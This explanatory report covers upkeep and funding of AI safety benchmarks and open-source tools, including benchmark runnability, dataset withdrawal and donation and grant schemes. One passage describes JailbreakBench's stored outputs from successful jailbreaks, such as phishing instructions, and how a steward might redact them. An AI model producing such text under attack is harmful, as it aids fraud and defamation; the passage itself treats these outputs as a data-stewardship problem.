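A benchmark with good questions is of little use if researchers can't run its code. In *Benchmark of Benchmarks*, Chu and colleagues tested 31 AI safety benchmarks on jailbreaks (prompts that get a model to ignore its safety rules), prompt injection (instructions hidden in material that a model reads), and hallucination (false statements that a model presents as fact). The benchmarks came out between ChatGPT's launch on 30 November 2022 and 1 November 2024, so the results may not hold for newer ones.

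Two doctoral researchers, one junior and one senior, separately tried to run each repository's example scripts on a powerful server. They gave up if four hours of setup and debugging weren't enough, and Chu and colleagues counted the better of the two results. The testing took more than 220 hours. The percentages in the paper convert to these counts:

| Result | Benchmarks | Share of all 31 | Share of the 24 with code |
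|---|---|---|---|
| Ran without modification | 12 | 39% | 50% |
| Ran after changes | 9 | 29% | 38% |
| Did not run | 3 | 10% | 13% |
| Repository had data but no code | 3 | 10% | – |
| No usable public repository | 4 | 13% | – |

Chu and colleagues report that 39% of benchmarks ran without modification, but their total includes seven with no public code, which they marked "Not Applicable." Their claim that 61% of repositories need modifications to run is too high for the same reason. Of the benchmarks with public code, half ran without modification.

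Only 16% of the 31 benchmarks had a flawless installation guide, and 6% had suitable ethical guidance in the repository. The most common faults in the code were mismatched package versions and file paths that didn't exist on the tester's machine. A version mismatch can appear years after release, when a package changes, but a bad path has usually been there from the start. The testers saw each repository at only one point in time, so their results can't distinguish decay from poor construction. Chu and colleagues found no significant improvement in runnability over the two years, though some half-years had only two or three benchmarks, too few to detect any but a large change.

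Version 1.0 of OpenAI's Python package changed how programs send requests to OpenAI's models. Twenty-one of the 27 public repositories used the package, and six of them had trouble with the change, mostly because they didn't specify which version to install. One tester rewrote the requests by following OpenAI's guide, while the other added code to translate between the old and new formats. Both got the benchmarks to run, but they made different changes and didn't document them. Two papers that report scores on the same benchmark may likewise have used different code.

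A steward can prevent much of this by pinning package versions and regularly running a small example. Another option is a container, which packages a program with everything it needs to run, but only one of the benchmarks came with one.

Researchers don't seem to avoid benchmarks with badly written code. Chu and colleagues measured adoption by citations per day and found no significant correlation with coding standards, such as the score from an automatic style checker. Adoption correlated strongly (0.71) with the h-index of the most prominent author, a measure of how often other people cite that author's papers. Benchmarks whose code ran unmodified had significantly more citations per day than those without accessible code, but benchmarks whose code needed changes did not.

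Citations are an imperfect measure of use, and prominent authors may also make better benchmarks, so fame isn't necessarily the cause. A set of 31 is also too small to rule out a modest effect of coding standards. Still, the results give benchmark authors more reason to keep their code running than to tidy it.

### Retired datasets that stay in use

A dataset can become unacceptable without any change to its files. DukeMTMC contained video of people walking around Duke University's campus, collected to test systems that track people across several cameras. Microsoft's MS-Celeb-1M had about 10 million images of people described as celebrities, though many were fairly ordinary people. In 2019, researchers and journalists reported that people in both datasets had not consented, and that companies tied to mass surveillance were using the images. The creators withdrew both datasets that April.

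Peng and colleagues examined 946 papers that cited DukeMTMC, MS-Celeb-1M, an older dataset called Labeled Faces in the Wild, or their derivatives. For DukeMTMC and MS-Celeb-1M, which were withdrawn in 2019, they sampled about a fifth of the papers. In the sampled papers from 2020, they found 73 uses of DukeMTMC or its derivatives and 54 of MS-Celeb-1M or its derivatives. Scaling up from the sample suggests roughly 365 and 270 uses in total. Some of this research probably began before the withdrawal, so not all of these researchers ignored it.

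All but one of the 73 uses of DukeMTMC involved a derivative, usually DukeMTMC-ReID, a set of cropped images for recognising the same person in different places. For MS-Celeb-1M, 11 uses involved the original, 17 a derived dataset and 26 a model already trained on the images. Deleting the original files did not affect any of these derived datasets or models.

The creators also didn't make it clear that people should stop using the datasets. Microsoft told the Financial Times that it had removed the dataset "because the research challenge is over". One of DukeMTMC's creators apologised in the student newspaper, but the dataset's website disappeared, along with its licence. When Tiny Images was withdrawn, by contrast, its creators used its website to ask people to stop using the dataset and delete their copies.

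A steward cannot easily reach everyone who has built on a dataset. Arvind Narayanan writes in Princeton CITP's *How the National AI Research Resource can steward the datasets it hosts* that at least 20 datasets incorporate Labeled Faces in the Wild. The websites for that dataset and DukeMTMC listed derivatives, but both lists were far from complete. A dataset's licence can require derivatives to link to the original's record, so that their users can find out if it is withdrawn, but derivatives may not pass on its terms. MS-Celeb-1M allowed only non-commercial research, and only three of 21 repositories with models trained on it repeated that restriction.

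Peng and colleagues chose these datasets because many papers cited them. A less popular alignment dataset would have fewer derivatives to trace, though its steward might also have less time to look for them.

### The LAION-5B withdrawal

In 2022, the German nonprofit LAION published LAION-5B, a list of 5.85 billion image addresses with captions. Developers used parts of it to train image generators such as Stable Diffusion. In December 2023, David Thiel of the Stanford Internet Observatory reported finding 3,226 entries suspected of leading to child sexual abuse material. LAION took the dataset offline that month.

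In August 2024 LAION released Re-LAION-5B, a cleaned version of LAION-5B. LAION had matched the dataset's entries against lists from child-protection organisations, including the Internet Watch Foundation, and removed 2,236 links. Matching spared its staff from viewing the images, but it could only find material already on the lists. LAION also explained how people with derivatives of the old dataset could use the new version to remove the same links.

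The removed links were about one in every 2.6 million, so their loss hardly matters for most research. The eight months without an official version were a bigger problem. The cleaned release also did not change models that developers had already trained on the original. A steward with less money or fewer contacts might have left the dataset offline for good, leaving users with only unofficial copies that still contained the links.

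### A procedure for retiring a dataset

Luccioni and colleagues (2021), in *A Framework for Deprecating Datasets*, propose a standard report that a steward publishes when a dataset should no longer be used. It covers the risks behind the decision, ways to limit the disruption, appeals, a timeline, what happens to the data afterwards, and checks by conferences and journals. San Joaquin and colleagues adapt the idea to benchmarks and add partial deprecation, in which the steward replaces or removes only the faulty part. The two proposals combine into five steps:

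1. Give the reasons and the evidence, and state whether they apply to the whole dataset or a part of it.
2. Post a notice with dates and a contact for appeals wherever people find the dataset, and write to its main users and the creators of known derivatives.
3. Keep a lasting record of the dataset's description, licence and versions, even if the files are gone.
4. Recommend a replacement if a good one exists, and explain how to interpret results from the old version.
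5. Decide who may still see the old data for audits or research, and how they can apply.

*Benchmark Data Repositories for Better Benchmarking* (2024) suggests that data repositories assign a new version number whenever a file changes and keep a dataset's deprecation report on the page its DOI links to. If the creators have disappeared, San Joaquin and colleagues would let a government agency or industry body publish the report instead. That body should consult independent experts and hear appeals, since it may have its own reasons for wanting a benchmark deprecated.

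Chu and colleagues found 1,803 model responses to jailbreak attempts in the companion repository of JailbreakBench, a widely cited test of attacks on models' safety training. Of these, 940 were labeled as coming from successful attacks, and they included complete phishing instructions and defamatory articles in plain text. The responses had no content warning, and anyone could download them.

The problem is the stored responses, so a partial deprecation would make more sense than retiring the whole benchmark. The report would describe the harmful text and the lack of any warning. Someone could reasonably appeal, arguing that the responses come from old models such as GPT-3.5, that newer models can produce similar text, and that a prominent warning would be enough. If the steward still decided to remove the text, announcing the removal months ahead would make little sense because it would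 give people time to copy the text.

The steward would have to remove the text from the current files and from the earlier versions that a GitHub repository stores, and write to the owners of the forks. The main repository had 59 forks and the companion had eight. The MIT licence lets the owners keep their copies, so the steward could only ask them to remove the text.

A new version could replace the harmful text in each response with a checksum and keep the question, attack method, model and success label. Researchers could still compute how often each attack worked, and old scores would remain valid. They could no longer check whether the labels were right, so the steward would need to give auditors the full text on request. The record would list both versions, and conferences could ask authors which one they used.

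### Withdrawal and reproducibility

Deleting a dataset makes it harder to check the papers that used it and hides what models were trained on. Peng and colleagues quote the researchers Kate Crawford and Trevor Paglen, who argue that people need to be able to study the datasets behind systems that affect everyday life.

Whether to delete a dataset depends on what is wrong with it. Deleting a saturated or mislabelled benchmark protects nobody, so it is enough to label the fault clearly and release a new version. The same is usually true of a contaminated benchmark, because AI companies have already trained on it. If a dataset contains photographs of people who didn't consent, each new copy may harm them, so the steward should restrict access to people with a good reason. The law doesn't allow ordinary research access to child sexual abuse material, so the steward can keep only a record of what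 was removed and why.

San Joaquin and colleagues note that benchmarks are easier to replace than training data, because developers can run a new test on a model straight away. But AI companies withdraw old models, so a steward who wants scores that span several years should run the replacement benchmark on older models while they are still available.

All of this takes time, and restricted access takes the most, because someone has to store the data and judge requests for as long as researchers want the data. Dataset creators told Peng and colleagues that their work already gets too little credit, and that having to maintain datasets might discourage them further. San Joaquin and colleagues recommend that creators write a retirement plan and name a contact when they first publish a dataset.

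## Donations and sponsorship for individual developers

A plan for retiring a dataset is only useful if someone has time to carry it out. Users can pay for some of that time by donating directly to a maintainer, who can accept the money without founding a company or applying for a grant.

### How money reaches a maintainer

On GitHub Sponsors, a developer or project sets up a profile with suggested amounts, such as $5 or $50 a month. Sponsors either give once or pay monthly until they cancel. Some developers offer perks in return, such as priority help with a bug. *Incentivizing Innovation in Open Source* (Conti, Gupta and colleagues, 2023) reports that GitHub charged nothing on sponsorships from personal accounts and 10% on those from organisations. Patreon works similarly but also serves artists and other creators.

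Open Collective collects money for a project and publishes every payment in and out. ESLint, a program that checks JavaScript and other code for mistakes, uses it. ESLint (2026) reports an income of $204,452 for 2025, about 70% of it through Open Collective. The project paid $13,824 to its fiscal sponsor, the nonprofit that holds its money, and $4,540 to payment processors, which together came to about 9% of its income. According to ESLint, its steering committee decides who gets paid, and donors can cancel at any time. Open Collective lists $1.16 million in contributions to ESLint over the years, 65% of it recurring.

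In other schemes, a company sets a budget and its list of software dependencies determines which projects get a share. *Modeling Dependency-Propagated Ecosystem Impact of Changes in Maintenance Activities* (Tsakpinis, Schwenger and Pretschner, 2026) gives as examples thanks.dev and Tidelift, which divides its customers' subscription fees this way. ESLint earned $11,338 through thanks.dev in 2025, though its team forgot to withdraw most of the money before the end of the year. These schemes can fund obscure components that no donor would think of. They are less likely to help an evaluation harness, because researchers usually run it on its own and companies rarely build it into a product.

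The Open Source Pledge, launched in 2024, aims to increase the total that companies give. Companies that join commit publicly to paying maintainers at least $2,000 a year for each developer they employ. An AI company with 500 developers that joined would pay at least $1 million a year and could send part of it to maintainers of research tools.

AI safety projects also raise money on Manifund, where applicants post a plan and a budget, and donors discuss them publicly before deciding whether to give. In the TransformerLens appeal, for example, one user's comment about how many projects relied on the library prompted another reader to donate. This funding usually covers only the period in the plan.

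### How much developers receive

Most projects don't ask for donations. *How to Not Get Rich* (Overney, Meinicke and colleagues, 2020) found 25,885 GitHub projects that linked to a donation service in their README, or about one in every 3,000 repositories. Among JavaScript packages on npm, the share was one in 470. Many repositories are exercises or abandoned experiments with no users, so these figures are a poor guide to how many active maintainers want money.

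Overney and colleagues then looked up the income of 817 npm projects that used Patreon or Open Collective. Over nine months, the median project received $55, while the mean was $6,108 because a few projects received far more than the rest. Thirty percent got nothing, and only about 5% got more than $1,000 a month. Among projects that received anything, those with more downloads and more stars (GitHub's version of a "like") tended to receive more. The number of other packages that depended on a project made no clear difference, so a little-known library can be important to other software and still receive little in donations.

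*Mapping GitHub Sponsorships* (Hiltz and Ghaleb, 2026) describes a program that continuously collects public data on GitHub Sponsors. It reports 7,343 sponsored accounts, 40,549 sponsoring accounts and 63,549 sponsorships, which is about nine sponsors for each sponsored account. If every sponsor gives $5 a month, the average sponsored account receives $43 a month. The mean may be slightly lower, because another 1,256 accounts both give and receive, and the sample's total adds up only if they are in neither of the first two groups. Counting them as recipients too gives about seven sponsors and $37 a month for each account.

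A typical developer probably has fewer sponsors than this, since a few popular accounts pull up the mean. Ecosyste.ms' *github-sponsors* lists $416,564 for the text editor Neovim. But the $5 is an assumption, and real incomes may be higher because many sponsors choose a larger amount and one-time gifts soon disappear from the public count. Organisations also give more, with an average sponsorship in 2022 nearly 15 times an individual's, according to GitHub's *$100 million for open source*.

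GitHub's totals allow another rough check. Its sponsorship program has more than 70,000 recipients and took five months to raise the latest $10 million, an average of about $29 a month per recipient. Some of the 70,000 may no longer have any sponsors, in which case the average for the rest is higher.

### Do donations lead to more upkeep?

Projects that receive donations tend to be more active than those that don't, but donors may prefer projects that are already active. To better isolate the effect of donations, Overney and colleagues compared activity in about 340 projects during the nine months before and after each project's first donation. Commits had been rising before the donation and slowly fell afterwards. Maintainers had also been taking longer to resolve issues. That time dropped by about 30% after the first donation, then began growing again by 4–5% a month. At that rate, the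 improvement would disappear in seven to nine months.

Even the brief improvement may not be due to the money. A maintainer who has a busy month may close more issues and also attract a first donor. In *My GitHub Sponsors profile is live!*, Fan, Xiao and colleagues (2024) found that developers opened slightly more pull requests in the week they announced their profile on Twitter than in the week before. Such an increase could look like an effect of sponsorship even if nobody had paid yet.

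The study by Overney and colleagues also provides little evidence about large donations, because only 16 of the projects received more than $1,000 in the nine months. Of 540 projects that received donations through Open Collective, 64% spent less than a quarter of what they had raised, though some may have been saving for a bigger job.

Conti and colleagues separated the effect of joining GitHub Sponsors from that of getting a sponsor. After GitHub launched the program, developers who joined created 54% more new repositories than similar developers who didn't. The two groups had followed the same trend before the launch, which makes the comparison more convincing. However, the researchers didn't know when each person joined, so they treated everyone who had joined by June 2022 as a member from the launch. A developer who started creating more repositories in 2020 for some other reason and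 joined a year later would add to the apparent effect.

Conti and colleagues calculate that developers created 16% fewer new repositories after getting their first sponsor, though the coefficient they report implies about 14%. Sponsored developers also opened fewer issues, while their commits did not change significantly. The size of the payments seemed to make little difference, because developers' activity did not change noticeably when GitHub stopped matching donations to them.

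Conti and colleagues count new repositories as innovation and suggest that payment weakens developers' own motivation. But the result could be good for upkeep, because every new project needs maintaining, and a developer who starts fewer projects but writes as much code may be taking better care of the old ones. The drop in issues is more worrying, because other maintainers may hear about fewer faults.

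Medappa, Tunc and Li found in *Sponsorship Funding in Open-Source Software* that sponsorship led contributors to review more pull requests but not to submit more of their own. They also posted fewer questions and answers on Stack Overflow, a site where programmers help each other. Projects often lack reviewers, so the increase in reviewing is the most encouraging of these results. But the study measures what happens when developers list themselves for sponsorship, whether or not anyone pays them. Some may have listed themselves because they already planned to spend more time on maintenance.

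### Quadratic funding

A funder can encourage donations by matching them. GitHub (2019) promised to add a dollar for every dollar a developer received in the first year, up to $5,000. Quadratic funding, which Vitalik Buterin, Zoë Hitzig and Glen Weyl proposed in 2018, gives more weight to the number of donors. If the donors give c₁, c₂ and so on up to cₙ, the project receives:

total = (√c₁ + √c₂ + … + √cₙ)²

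Under quadratic funding, a project's total funding is the square of the sum of the square roots of its donations. A matching pool pays the difference between this total and the donations. With an unlimited pool, 100 gifts of $10 yield (100 × √10)² = $100,000, of which the pool pays $99,000. One gift of $1,000 yields $1,000, and the pool adds nothing.

In theory, quadratic funding gives a public good exactly the right amount of money. If S is the sum of the square roots of all donations, a donor who has given c raises the project's total by S/√c dollars by giving one more dollar. A self-interested donor stops when giving another dollar brings them only a dollar's worth of benefit, so each dollar added to the total is then worth √c/S dollars to them. These values add up to 1 across all donors, so another dollar of funding is worth exactly one dollar to them collectively, which satisfies the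 Samuelson condition.

Matching pools are limited, so organisers may have to reduce every match by the same proportion. Suppose two projects each raise $1,000 and share a pool of $10,000.

| Donations | Match from an unlimited pool | Match from a $10,000 pool |
|---|---|---|
| 100 gifts of $10 | $99,000 | $8,049 |
| 25 gifts of $40 | $24,000 | $1,951 |

The project with more donors still gets a larger match, but the theoretical result no longer holds. An extra dollar now brings in much less matching money, and that money comes out of the other project's match.

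Donors can also cheat. If the second project's supporters used fake accounts to split their $1,000 into 100 gifts of $10, its match would rise from $1,951 to $5,000. Organisers can check donors' identities, but this doesn't stop real people from agreeing to support each other's projects, or a project from secretly refunding its donors. Many alignment researchers know each other, so they can spot fake accounts more easily, but it's also easier for them to trade donations.

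Specialist tools would do badly in a quadratic funding pool shared with popular software. If every donor gives the same amount, a tool with 300 donors gets about 100 times the match of a tool with 30. A funder who wants to try quadratic funding for alignment tools should therefore give them their own pool.

### Why ESLint stopped paying outside contributors

In 2022, ESLint began using some of its donations to pay people outside its team for useful contributions. It set aside $1,000 a month at first, and later 10% of its monthly income. By the end of 2025 it had paid out $51,180, nearly half of it that year. ESLint's *Retiring the contributor pool* (13 November 2026) announced the end of the programme. Nicholas Zakas, who created ESLint, wrote that cost was not the reason. Most first-time contributors hadn't known about the money, but it had encouraged some people to come back, and a few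 eventually joined the team.

The trouble was AI-generated pull requests, which ESLint welcomed but decided not to pay for because their authors hadn't spent much time learning how the program worked. It asked contributors to disclose AI use, but some didn't. As models improved, the team found it harder to tell whether a person or AI had written a pull request. Others then began accusing contributors of using AI, in public comments and in private messages to Zakas. By November most of the pull requests came from AI, and the team was tired of investigating them.

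Curl had ended its bug bounty nine months earlier after a flood of poor AI-generated reports. Both projects paid for individual submissions, which AI had made easy to produce. ESLint wanted to attract people who would learn the code and stay, and paying for every useful change, including those written by AI, would not have served that goal. It would probably also have brought in even more AI-written changes to review. Paying a trusted maintainer by the hour avoids this problem and also funds the reviewing.

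### What a few hundred users can pay for

Donations barely support even some very popular tools. ESLint had more than 70 million downloads a week at the end of 2025, yet it spent $57,698 more than it received that year, after a similar loss in 2024. At ESLint's rate of $80 an hour for senior team members, its 2025 income after fees would buy about 2,300 hours of work, a little more than one full-time job. Four companies together gave $88,000, or 43% of ESLint's income.

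If an alignment tool has 300 users and one in ten gives $5 a month, it receives $150 a month, which pays for less than two hours of work at ESLint's rate. Meyer asked for $5,000 a month to work on TransformerLens. All 300 users would have to give about $17 a month each to raise that much.

Small donations can pay for a web address, some hosting and perhaps an occasional repair. Regular upkeep needs larger donors, most obviously the labs that use the tool. One lab giving $500 a month contributes as much as 100 people giving $5 each, although losing that lab would hurt more than losing any one of them. An appeal on Manifund better suits a job with a clear end, such as converting a set of benchmarks to a new file format, because donors can judge the plan and the price. The maintainer should also ask a lab or two for a yearly commitment, since the converted benchmarks will still need repairs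 after the appeal money runs out.

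## Grants, public contracts and endowments

Before 2014, donors gave the encryption project OpenSSL about $2,000 a year. After engineers found the Heartbleed bug in it, companies and governments began to spend much more on upkeep, mostly through funding with an end date.

### OpenSSL before and after Heartbleed

Heartbleed, a vulnerability in OpenSSL, let attackers steal private keys and passwords remotely. *The Impact of a Major Security Event on an Open Source Project* (Walden, 2020) cites an estimate that it exposed 24–55% of popular encrypted websites. OpenSSL had 11 developers, who volunteered much of their time, and nearly 1,500 open issues. MIT Technology Review's *Where's the Next Heartbleed Bug Lurking* counted one full-time employee, while Walden counts none.

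OpenSSL also sold consulting and support, though this never brought in more than $1 million. Its customers wanted specific features or fixes. Steve Marquess, who handled the project's contracts, said in a 2014 article reposted by Portside that this work left no time for audits and code reviews, "the unsexy activities that lead to a quality code base". In a post linked by Zeus News, he wrote that about $100,000 of signed contracts were waiting because no qualified developer was free. That was only 400 hours of work at OpenSSL's rate of $250 an hour, so more money would have achieved little until more people knew the code.

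A few weeks after the Heartbleed bug became public, the Linux Foundation launched the Core Infrastructure Initiative. Nineteen companies committed almost $4 million, according to OpenForum Europe's *More than a year after Heartbleed has anything changed*. The initiative paid for two full-time OpenSSL developers, a code audit and an in-person team meeting. Donations paid for two more developers. The initiative also funded other neglected projects, including the software that synchronizes computers' clocks (Linux Foundation's *Answering the Call for Werner Kochs Everywhere*).

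By the end of 2016, OpenSSL's developers were making three times as many commits a month and had fixed 91 vulnerabilities. Walden found that the big changes to the code began only in February 2015, ten months after Heartbleed. The team had spent those ten months recruiting, writing policies and planning, so a six-month grant would have run out before the main work started. Heartbleed also brought OpenSSL attention and new contributors, so it is unclear how much would have improved without the money.

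### Does money that follows a disaster last?

The founders of the Core Infrastructure Initiative wanted to act before disasters happened, and the Linux Foundation's *Newly formed Core Infrastructure Initiative is the industry's collective response* promised reviews to identify important projects' needs. But the initiative paid OpenSSL's two developers for only three years, according to *Using Conway's Law for good* (2025). The same source quotes OpenSSL as saying that support contracts have been its main income since 2020. OpenSSL thus returned to a type of income it had before Heartbleed. Its commercial company now pays people to develop the software as well as to serve customers (OpenSSL, 2023).

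Companies have funded open-source security in general for longer than they have funded any one project. The Linux Foundation now hosts the Open Source Security Foundation, an industry group whose Alpha-Omega project has made over 70 grants worth more than $20 million, an average of roughly $290,000. Alpha-Omega's backers include Anthropic, Google DeepMind and OpenAI. The Linux Foundation has announced another $12.5 million for this kind of work. Interest revived after the log4j vulnerability of 2021, which led to a White House meeting on open-source security the next month.

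Alignment tools probably won't have a failure that draws as much attention as Heartbleed. When a bug in the EleutherAI harness corrupted answers to science questions, it exposed no passwords, and the fix got one line in the release notes. Alpha-Omega might still take an interest in the security of a harness that holds API keys, but security is a small part of the harness's upkeep.

### Germany's maintenance contracts

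The German government set up the Sovereign Tech Fund in October 2022, with €11.5 million for its first year. Since November 2024 it has been the main programme of the larger Sovereign Tech Agency. The fund's maintenance and development contracts are worth at least €50,000, with no upper limit, and last 6 to 24 months. *Building a Method* (Domenech Burin, 2026) reports that the fund has provided €39 million to more than 110 projects, an average of about €350,000 each.

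Each contract lists the work the project will do. Curl's, for example, covered 122 known bugs and support for newer versions of HTTP, the protocol that browsers use to fetch web pages. One with the OpenJS Foundation, which supports many JavaScript projects, paid for shared testing systems and for retiring inactive projects responsibly. Contracts like these are better suited to jobs that somebody can describe in advance than to reviewing pull requests as they arrive.

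The agency therefore also has a fellowship that pays maintainers themselves. The foundation behind the Rust programming language started a similar program in August 2026, when it named its first Maintainers in Residence with $350,000 in initial funding (Rust Foundation's *Congratulations to the First Round of Rust Project Maintainers in Residence* (2026)).

### What the contracts changed

To measure the effect of a contract, a researcher has to estimate what the project would have done without it. The synthetic control method does this by combining unfunded projects. Suppose a repository had 100 commits a quarter before its contract, while two unfunded repositories had 60 and 140, and their average rose and fell with the funded repository's total. After the contract started, the unfunded average was 90 and the funded repository had 216 commits a quarter. The estimated effect is an increase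 of 140% over the 90 commits expected without the contract.

Domenech Burin used a generalised version on 12 repositories from four of the fund's earliest projects: curl, the Fortran programming language, and PyPI and RubyGems, which distribute Python and Ruby code. The method finds patterns over time in a comparison group, here 62 unfunded repositories of similar importance, judged partly by how much other software depended on them. It then measures how closely each funded repository followed those patterns before its contract, and uses this to project how the repository would have developed without the contract.

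| Outcome | Estimated change | p-value |
|---|---|---|
| Commits | +144% | 0.006 |
| New pull requests | +138% | 0.04 |
| Merged pull requests | +176% | 0.04 |
| New issues | +249% | 0.0001 |
| Closed issues | +127% | 0.16 |
| Contributors | +3% | 0.93 |
| Releases | −48% | 0.06 |

The p-value is the probability of an estimate at least this far from zero if the contracts had no effect. The changes in closed issues, contributors and releases are not significant at the usual threshold of 0.05, but this does not show that nothing changed. The best estimate is that maintainers closed more than twice as many issues and published about half as many releases, though the data are too noisy to rule out chance.

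Domenech Burin, a data scientist at the agency, recommends treating the results as a sign of the effect's direction rather than as precise estimates. The sample is also closer to four cases than to 12, because five of the 12 repositories belong to PyPI. The paper reports 54 quarters of pre-funding data beginning in 2015, but fewer than 50 quarters have passed since then. The best comparison would be with projects that the agency shortlisted but couldn't afford, though those projects hadn't agreed to the use of their data for research.

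Even a perfect estimate of commits would be weak evidence of whether users were better off, because commits only show that people made the code changes the agency paid for. For curl, a more useful measure would be how many of the 122 bugs are gone. Clearing old bugs did nothing to stop the security reports that overwhelmed curl's maintainers in 2026, after the contract.

### Science funders

The Chan Zuckerberg Initiative, the philanthropy of Mark Zuckerberg and Priscilla Chan, ran the largest programme for scientific open-source software. Over six rounds it gave $58 million to more than 230 projects, mostly tools for biology and medicine. The initiative's *Insights and Impact From Five Cycles of Essential Open Source Software* found that maintainers of mature projects usually felt able to handle the technical work, but they wanted more help with project management, recruiting contributors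 and keeping the project going.

The team behind that programme now runs a successor, the Open Source for Science Fund, which began in May 2026 with $20 million from the research organisation Biohub and the charity Wellcome. Renaissance Philanthropy, which hosts the fund, describes the funds it runs as "time-bound" (Renaissance Philanthropy's *Open Source for Science Fund Launches to Power AI-Driven Discovery* (2026)). On 30 November the fund announced its first 18 grants, worth $10.1 million over two years, after receiving 423 letters of intent. Reviewers considered the quality of each project's existing software and its importance for AI-driven research, and many of the grants will help AI agents operate the tools (Open Source for Science Fund's *Meet Our Inaugural Cohort* (2026)). Routine maintenance alone might have been harder to fund.

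The US National Science Foundation (NSF) has a programme for research software and data services that is awaiting new rules and isn't accepting proposals. Under the old rules, a project could get support for at most ten years, plus one final award of up to $1 million to help it find other income. NSF's *Cyberinfrastructure for Sustained Scientific Innovation (CSSI)* set aside up to $4 million of a $34 million budget for these final awards.

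A newer NSF programme, *Pathways to Enable Secure Open-Source Ecosystems (PESOSE)*, is open, with $40 million for 40 to 60 awards and a deadline of 2 March 2027. It pays for organisations to manage open-source projects and for security improvements, including protection against insider threats like the attack on xz. Only American organisations can receive awards, so a US nonprofit with an evaluation harness might qualify, but Generality Labs, the London group that runs Inspect Evals, would not.

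European public money is competitive too. In August 2026, NLnet (2026), a Dutch foundation that distributes EU funds, chose 60 projects from 599 proposals.

### What scikit-learn's developers think of their funders

Governments and companies both fund scikit-learn, a widely used Python library for machine learning. *Public-private funding models in open source software development* (Osborne, 2024) draws on interviews with 25 of its maintainers and funders. Inria, a French public research institute, has supported scikit-learn since 2010, spending about €1.5 million over 13 years. In November 2021, the French government announced €32 million for scikit-learn and related tools.

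Scikit-learn's maintainers liked being able to plan years ahead. But officials first wanted them to expand into deep learning, to give France an alternative to the American libraries PyTorch and TensorFlow. The maintainers refused and insisted on enough money for upkeep. The officials agreed, but also asked for new free tools that wouldn't compete with French companies, which is difficult because a free tool competes with anyone who sells a similar one. Seventeen months after the announcement, the money still hadn't arrived. Scikit-learn could wait because it had other income, but a project with one funder might have lost its staff.

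Companies pay €30,000 to €100,000 a year to join scikit-learn's consortium and advise on its plans. They understood the need for upkeep better, because their own products rely on the library, but they wanted things in return. One sponsor asked for documentation changes that two maintainers considered free advertising. The community manager also told Osborne that companies' code contributions were useful but made more work for the maintainers, and that he would rather the companies paid for a maintainer.

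Osborne concludes that a mix of funders protects a project's independence. That is plausible, but scikit-learn is famous enough to attract several funders at once, and its maintainers could say no to a government partly because they didn't need its money at the time.

### Endowments

An endowment invests donations and spends only part of the fund each year, so the money can last indefinitely. US universities typically spend about 5% a year. At that rate, employing a maintainer who costs $90,000 a year requires a fund of $1.8 million ($90,000 ÷ 0.05).

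The Open Source Endowment, which opened to the public in February 2026, is the first endowment for open-source software in general. Its *Our Mission* lists a fund of $777,000 from 117 donors. Spending five percent of that each year would provide about $39,000, less than half the cost of that one maintainer. The endowment plans to use data on dependencies and maintainers to choose valuable projects at high risk, and to give them grants of about $5,000.

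Even a $1.8 million endowment may not be enough to pay a maintainer forever. If the fund spends 5% at the start of each year, beginning with a $90,000 salary, and earns 7% on the rest, it grows by 1.65% a year. If pay rises by 3% a year, then after 20 years the 5% covers only about 77% of the salary. To keep up, the fund would have to spend less at first or earn more.

A single tool is also an odd thing to endow. The founder's launch post, *It's time for the Open Source Endowment*, argues that endowments suit causes with no end, and that particular programs and programming languages don't last long enough. This applies even more to alignment tools, because AI changes so quickly that few people would expect researchers to be using today's harnesses in 2046. The same $1.8 million could pay four maintainers for five years, even if it earned no interest. An endowment makes more sense for the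 field as a whole, if its trustees can move money to new tools as old ones fall out of use.

### Who pays for alignment tools

The UK government funds the alignment tool Inspect through AISI, AI companies pay staff to build others such as Petri, and individual donors and small funds have paid for much of the work on TransformerLens. The largest philanthropic funder is Coefficient Giving, which was called Open Philanthropy when it funded the volunteer cohorts at Inspect Evals.

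Coefficient Giving's *AI Safety and Security Need More Funders* (2025) says the organisation and its main partner, Good Ventures, make up "a concentrated share" of AI safety philanthropy, but gives no percentage. It estimates that climate philanthropy, at $9–15 billion in 2023, was about 20 times as large as AI safety philanthropy in 2024. That puts the AI safety total at roughly $450–750 million, and the share that goes to shared tools is unknown. The estimate excludes government funding and AI companies' spending on their own staff.

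When funding is concentrated, one funder's mistake affects the whole field. Coefficient Giving admits it was slow to increase its funding for technical safety research, and was glad a smaller fund had acted sooner. It also writes that many of its top grantees want less than half their money to come from a single source.

If each funder has an 80% chance of renewing its support in a given year, a tool with one funder has a 20% chance of losing all its income. With three funders who decide independently, that chance falls to 0.8%, although the chance of losing at least one funder rises to 49%. These figures don't hold if all three follow the same advice. Coefficient Giving advises more than 20 individual donors on AI safety, so a tool can have several funders and still depend on one organisation's opinion of it.

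Funders also find it easier to point to something new. Coefficient Giving lists among its successes funding the creation of Cybench, a test of models' hacking ability that developers and government institutes run before a model's release. Cybench needs maintenance to remain useful, and the article doesn't mention who pays for that. Coefficient Giving does fund some continuing work, including Epoch AI's public data on AI models, which would be of little use if nobody updated it. Still, an applicant who wants to maintain a five-year-old harness may feel some pressure to also propose a new feature, which would then need upkeep.

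### Project grants, retainers and salaries

A project grant pays for a defined piece of work, such as the TransformerLens redesign, but applying for one takes time. The Open Source for Science Fund awarded 18 grants, to about a tenth of the teams that submitted full proposals. If a proposal takes 40 hours, applicants together spend about 400 hours for every grant awarded. At the $80 an hour that ESLint pays senior team members, that time is worth $32,000. This is about 6% of the fund's average grant, but would be 64% of a $50,000 grant.

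Short grants make this worse. If a funder takes five months to decide, a maintainer on a one-year grant has to reapply in the seventh month, when there may be little to report. Someone with a family or a mortgage may start looking for another job at the same time.

Under a retainer, a funder pays a regular fee for an agreed amount of a maintainer's time, whatever work comes up. This suits reviewing, updating dependencies and answering users. Five small libraries that could not each afford to hire somebody could share one maintainer, who would spend a day a week on each. AISI's contracts with Arcadia Impact for Inspect Evals worked somewhat like this, but one lasted only three months. A funder could instead sign for two years and decide on renewal after the first, so that the maintainer always has at least a year's notice. The funder should also ask for a short public record of issues answered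 and releases made, because outsiders can't easily tell whether a quiet month means the tool is in good order or nobody looked at it.

A salaried post offers the most security and can make upkeep part of a career. Inria's long support for scikit-learn shows that a public institute can fund such work for more than a decade. A salaried post is also the most expensive choice, and the employer can move the maintainer to other work. It would be wasteful for a tool that needs only a few days of work a month.

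In 2025, Inspect Evals seemed to need nearly two full-time engineers. Salaries make sense at that scale, with project grants for larger changes. A library that one person can maintain in a day a week needs a retainer, plus a few paid days each year for a second person to learn the code. OpenSSL's 400 hours of unfilled contracts show that money achieves little when nobody has already paid for that training.

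## Foundations and fiscal sponsors

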